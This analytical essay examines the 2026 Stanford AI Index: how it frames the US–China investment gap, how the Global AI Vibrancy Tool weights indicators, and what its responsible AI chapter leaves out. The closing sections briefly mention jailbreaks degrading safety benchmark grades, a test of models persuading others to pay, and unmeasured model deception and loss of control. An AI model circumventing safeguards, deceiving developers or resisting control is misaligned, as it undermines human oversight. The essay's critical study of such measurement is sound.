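Top takeaway 7 of the 2026 edition puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The figures come from Quid, which takes its records of companies and deals from two commercial databases, Capital IQ and Crunchbase. Quid counts private funding, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. The figures leave out 324 of the 5,505 funding events in 2025 because the parties did not disclose the amounts.

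Quid's figures count investment by the location of the company that receives it, regardless of where the money comes from. Stanford HAI blurs this distinction in its chapter highlights by describing the United States as "committing 23 times more than China". Some of the money came from abroad. SoftBank, a Japanese company, led OpenAI's $40 billion funding round, which equals 14% of the American total.

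The private investment figures also leave out what companies spend from their own budgets. The chapter puts Google's capital expenditure in 2025 at more than $150 billion, but its parent company, Alphabet, reported about $91 billion. Even the lower figure is about a third of the American total for private investment and seven times the Chinese total. Much of it paid for the data centres that AI needs, though not all of it was for AI. Chinese technology companies also spend their own money, but the chapter's chart of capital expenditure covers only five American companies. The private investment figures therefore understate spending in both countries, and including internal budgets could widen the American lead in dollars.

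Stanford HAI itself cautions that private figures alone "likely understate" China's investment, because they leave out government guidance funds, which are Chinese state-backed funds that invest in chosen industries. It cites Beraja and colleagues (2024), four economists who estimate that these funds invested $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies.

It doesn't estimate by how much, but a rough calculation is possible. Spread evenly over 24 years, $184 billion is about $7.7 billion a year. If the funds invested that much in 2025, the ratio would fall from 23 to about 14. If they made all their AI investments in the last ten of those years, the annual figure would be $18.4 billion and the ratio would be about 9, which is still a very large American lead.

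Over a longer period the state funds matter more. Quid's totals for 2013–25 are $757.3 billion for the United States and $131.8 billion for China, a ratio of 5.7. Adding the full $184 billion estimated for China's state funds lowers the ratio to 2.4. This probably narrows the gap too much, because the appendix to the Stanford HAI report lists government stakes among the investments in Quid's data, so the sum may count some money twice. It also omits the US government's spending on AI contracts and grants, which was about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024. However, the estimate for China stops in 2023, and China announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies in March 2025.

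The top takeaway itself includes the caveat about guidance funds, and some of the press repeated it. Quartz strengthened it, reporting that the private figure "significantly understates" China's spending. But some coverage still described the ratio too broadly. The Next Web gave the caveat but called the figure a "23-to-1 spending ratio", although it covers only private investment. China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise* opens by describing China as catching up despite a "23-fold US investment advantage" and uses the word "private" only later. A reader could easily conclude that the United States spends 23 times as much on AI as China, which Quid's data cannot show. That reading also exaggerates how cheaply China has caught up, because it leaves out state funding.

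## National competition and catastrophic risk in the report's framing

The 23-to-1 investment ratio is one of several headline findings that compare countries. Three of the fifteen top takeaways in the 2026 edition have headlines about a country's lead or the gap between countries: the closing gap between American and Chinese models, the number of American data centres, and American investment. Four more compare countries in their text, on AI adoption, skills, open-source development and trust in governments. None of the fifteen uses the word "race", but Caixin Global (2026) described the near-tie between American and Chinese models as "a new phase in the global AI race". Fortune reported that China had "taken a bite out of" the American lead.

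### Arguments over comparing countries

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race is dangerous even when no race exists, because it encourages developers and governments to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation harder. If enough people believe such talk, they argued, a real race may follow. They were writing about political rhetoric in general, not the AI Index.

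*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a more specific reason to worry about a published scoreboard. In its mathematical model, several teams compete to build a very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to skimp on precautions. On this model, news that a gap "has effectively closed" would be dangerous. However, the model assumes that the winner takes everything, and AI companies can already see each other's scores on public leaderboards. They probably learn little from the Index, though politicians may learn more.

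The case for comparing countries is that governments want to know where they stand. They fund research, pass laws and issue visas within their own borders, and many statistics are already reported by country. Nestor Maslej, then project manager of the AI Index, said in Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) that stories about which countries lead had become more prominent than ever, and that he wanted to "ground these geopolitical AI narratives in fact". Such facts can ease fears as well as raise them. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but better intelligence showed that the United States was ahead.

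Some country data don't fit the framing of a contest between two powers. American data centres depend on one foundry in Taiwan, which makes almost every leading AI chip. The United States ranks 24th in the use of generative AI, at 28.3% of the population, compared with 61% in Singapore.

It therefore seems reasonable to collect data by country, but the choice of headlines is harder to defend. The co-chairs of the 2026 edition write in their joint message that leading models are "nearly indistinguishable from one another", which describes much the same convergence as the second takeaway without mentioning a country.

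### How the Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks countries

The Index most explicitly presents AI as a contest between countries in its Global AI Vibrancy Tool, an interactive website that scores 36 countries. The tool is a composite index, combining many indicators into a single score. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 42 indicators grouped into eight "pillars", such as research, economy and infrastructure.

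The calculation has three steps. The first puts each indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

In 2023, for example, the United States had 61 notable models, the most of any country, and China had 15. If the lowest country had none, China would score about 25. The second step takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and the third takes a weighted average of the pillars.

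Four senior members of the AI Index team chose the weights. Each gave every indicator and pillar a weight from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. The weights reflect data availability as well as importance. The four considered education and responsible AI relatively important, but both pillars have a weight of only 2, partly because the data are limited.

The weighting has some odd results. The number of AI laws a country passes makes up 10/26 of the policy pillar, which makes up 4/35 of the total, so laws account for 4.4% of the final score, compared with 3.7% for notable models and 3.6% for private investment. A country that goes from passing the fewest AI laws to passing the most gains 4.4 points, regardless of what the laws do. That is more than the 4.25 points between the United Arab Emirates, in fifth place for 2023, and Japan, in ninth. Internet speed also counts for slightly more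 than notable models, although Fattorini and colleagues criticise other indexes for using indicators that aren't specific to AI. These observations are based on the published weights, not on a named critic's objections.

Missing data are another problem. For 2023, the team had data on 35 of the 42 indicators for China and 41 for the United States. When a country lacks a figure that others have, the tool substitutes the median of all the countries, so up to six of China's figures are medians rather than measurements of China.

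Fattorini and colleagues are open about much of this. They publish the weights, let users change them with sliders, and warn that small changes can reorder countries outside the top few. They also write that the tool follows best practice, including "thorough robustness checks", but their methodology section doesn't describe any. It mentions sensitivity analysis, which would show how much the ranking depends on such choices, only as a possible future feature.

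The tool offers several other views of the same data, including three sub-indices that each use only some of the indicators.

| View of the 2023 data | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default ranking | United States | China | United Kingdom |
| Per person | Luxembourg | Singapore | United States |
| Innovation | United States | China | India |
| Economic competitiveness | United States | China | Luxembourg |
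| Policy, governance and public engagement | United States | United Kingdom | Belgium |

The American lead in total activity is fairly robust. The United States scored 70.06 in the default ranking, against 40.17 for China and 27.21 for the United Kingdom, and it comes first in all three sub-indices. A user would have to put most of the weight on something like education, where the United Kingdom leads, to change the top position. Luxembourg ranks first per person, with 46.84 points to the United States' 27.29. The better measure depends on the purpose. A company choosing where to find many AI engineers needs totals, while a small country judging its own policies learns more from per-person figures.

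### The 2025 ranking and its uses

In the 2025 ranking, the United States scored 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59. NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* presented India's third place as evidence of its "key role in the global AI race". India had ranked fourth for 2023 with 25.54 points, so it rose a place even though its score fell.

It is unclear how much of India's rise reflects changes in India and how much reflects changes in the ranking method. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and reduced the number of indicators. According to AI Spectrum India, the new ranking uses 23 indicators in seven pillars and combines education, workforce and diversity into a Talent pillar, a change that suits India's strengths in skills and hiring. Stanford HAI would have to score the 2023 data by the new method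 to separate the two effects.

The ranking has nevertheless been useful to India's government. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, cited India's third place in Stanford's ranking to reject the suggestion that the country belonged in a second tier of AI powers. He used the rank as a mark of status, whereas the aim given on Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* page is to identify indicators that can "guide policy decisions".

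The tool also gives a very different picture of the United States' lead over China from the one in the 2026 report. Stanford HAI announced the 2023 ranking in November 2024 under the heading "China in Second, But Falling Behind" and wrote that the United States was "quickly pulling away". Three months later, by the Index's own account, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American one. The American lead in vibrancy grew from about 30 points to 42 between the two rankings, while the gap in Arena scores almost disappeared. Vibrancy and Arena scores measure different things, so these results don't contradict each other.

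### Why the Index changed its mind about ranking

The Index's makers once declined to publish a ranking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* (2019) introduced the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, warning that comparisons between countries are "notoriously tricky". The tool's early introductory text, which a personal website reproduces under the title *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, explained that reducing varied measures to one number "can be highly subjective or skewed". The makers thought it more responsible to let readers set the parameters. In *HAI Institute’s latest AI Index Report covers 3 times as many data sets*, they called the tool more useful than "an arbitrary single ranking of countries".

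Yoav Shoham, who chaired the steering committee at the time, told VentureBeat (2019) that ranking countries would "distort things" and was "way premature". He added that something like a ranking would eventually be a good idea, so the Index didn't break a promise by publishing one later. By 2024 the Index had more data, and Maslej thought the public debate lacked facts.

More data make a ranking less premature, but the weights remain subjective. Stanford HAI responds that users can adjust them. In 2019, though, adjustable settings were offered instead of a ranking. Now they come with a default, and the press reports the resulting ranking as Stanford's verdict. Stanford HAI could reduce the problem by publishing the range of ranks each country receives under many plausible weightings. The United States would probably stay first under nearly all of them, while Japan's rank might vary by several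 places.

Stanford's country ranking might well still be worth having, because its weights are at least public and governments could easily find another ranking if Stanford withdrew it. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) covered nine AI indexes, most of which score countries.

### What the responsible AI chapter measures

In the 2024 version of the tool, a country's score for responsible AI depends entirely on how many papers on the subject its researchers have at six conferences. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of that year's edition, also counts these papers by country. The American count fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while the Chinese count rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI calls this reversal consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall. But that lead is not new, so it can't explain why the American count halved in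 a year when the total grew by 19%.

The rest of the chapter is much broader, with a framework of 14 dimensions in three layers. The first layer concerns what an AI system should achieve, such as privacy, fairness and factual accuracy. The second concerns security, safety and robustness, and the third accountability and human oversight. The definition of safety is broad enough to include catastrophic risk, since it covers risks to people's physical well-being and to political systems. The examples are more ordinary: an industrial control system that falls back to manual control, and an employer who has a person review an AI tool's rejections of job applicants.

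The chapter's best-known figure is its count of AI incidents, which rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The count comes from the AI Incident Database, whose editors review reports of cases where AI caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI warns that the database favours English-language media and prominent cases, and that its editors keep adding incidents for past years. The OECD's automated monitor, which searches news in several languages, recorded an average of 326 incidents a month in the half-year to January 2026, almost as many as the database recorded for all of 2025.

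Both counts are rising, but they can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous per use, because the number of users is rising too. In a survey by the AI Index and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that reported any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The counts also don't measure severity. A simple count would give a death the same weight as one of the chapter's examples, a set of fake websites that imitated a bankrupt fabric retailer.

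The safety benchmarks mostly test whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. HELM Safety averages the results of five tests, on subjects such as social bias, self-harm and harassment. Most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, so this benchmark is close to saturation too. AILuminate grades models from "Poor" to "Excellent" on prompts in 12 categories of hazard. Most models did well in normal use, but nearly all did worse when testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak results list the models only by number, so readers can't use them to choose a safer one.

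### Where catastrophic risk appears

The chapter doesn't measure how often models deceive their developers or resist control, or how much they would help someone make a biological weapon. This is an observation about the chapter, not a published criticism. AI News (2026) makes the related complaint that most coverage of the 2026 edition skipped its findings on AI safety.

The report gives catastrophic risk some coverage. One of AILuminate's 12 categories covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the chapter gives only overall grades. A table of nine responsible AI benchmarks includes Cybench, which tests hacking, WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons, and MakeMePay, which tests whether one model can persuade another to give it money. The table shows only whether developers reported a result for seven leading models, and five of its 63 entries are filled. The closest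 coverage of loss of control is in the survey, where 44% of organisations considered "autonomous/unintended system actions" a relevant risk and 29% were doing something about it. These are managers' opinions, and such actions could be as minor as an agent deleting the wrong file.

The Index's 2024 edition gave a reason for this caution, listing among its findings that extreme AI risks are difficult to analyse. Scholars disagreed about whether to focus on immediate harms or existential threats, and it was hard to tell which claims had a scientific basis. The 2026 chapter adds a practical reason. Developers test their models for such dangers but rarely publish results that can be compared.

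These are good reasons for not printing a probability of catastrophe, but weaker reasons for leaving out evidence about the abilities and safeguards on which the risk depends, because others have reported it. The second International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out two months before the 2026 AI Index and covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make weapons.

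The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has experts grade AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In the summer 2025 edition, none of the seven companies got more than a D for existential safety. These grades are judgements published by an organisation that campaigns on extreme risks, but Stanford HAI already uses expert judgement where it lacks direct measurements. In the same chapter, it scores countries on privacy and fairness using a survey that 138 researchers completed in 2023 and 2024.

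Some critics of AI would defend the chapter's priorities. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued in a 2023 statement that AI is already causing harm, and that imagined apocalypses distract from the companies responsible for that harm. The chapter's five pages on language show what attention to present harms can reveal, in this case that speakers of some dialects are already worse off. On a reasoning test in standard Slovenian, the model Mistral Medium 3.1 got 90% right. In the Cerkno dialect it got 53.2%, which is little better than guessing because each question had two possible answers.

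This is a good argument for keeping those pages, but a 423-page report has room for both national competition and catastrophic risk. The table of benchmarks that developers rarely report takes up half a page. A second table could list which companies publish their own tests for biological misuse, hacking and loss of control, and what those tests found.
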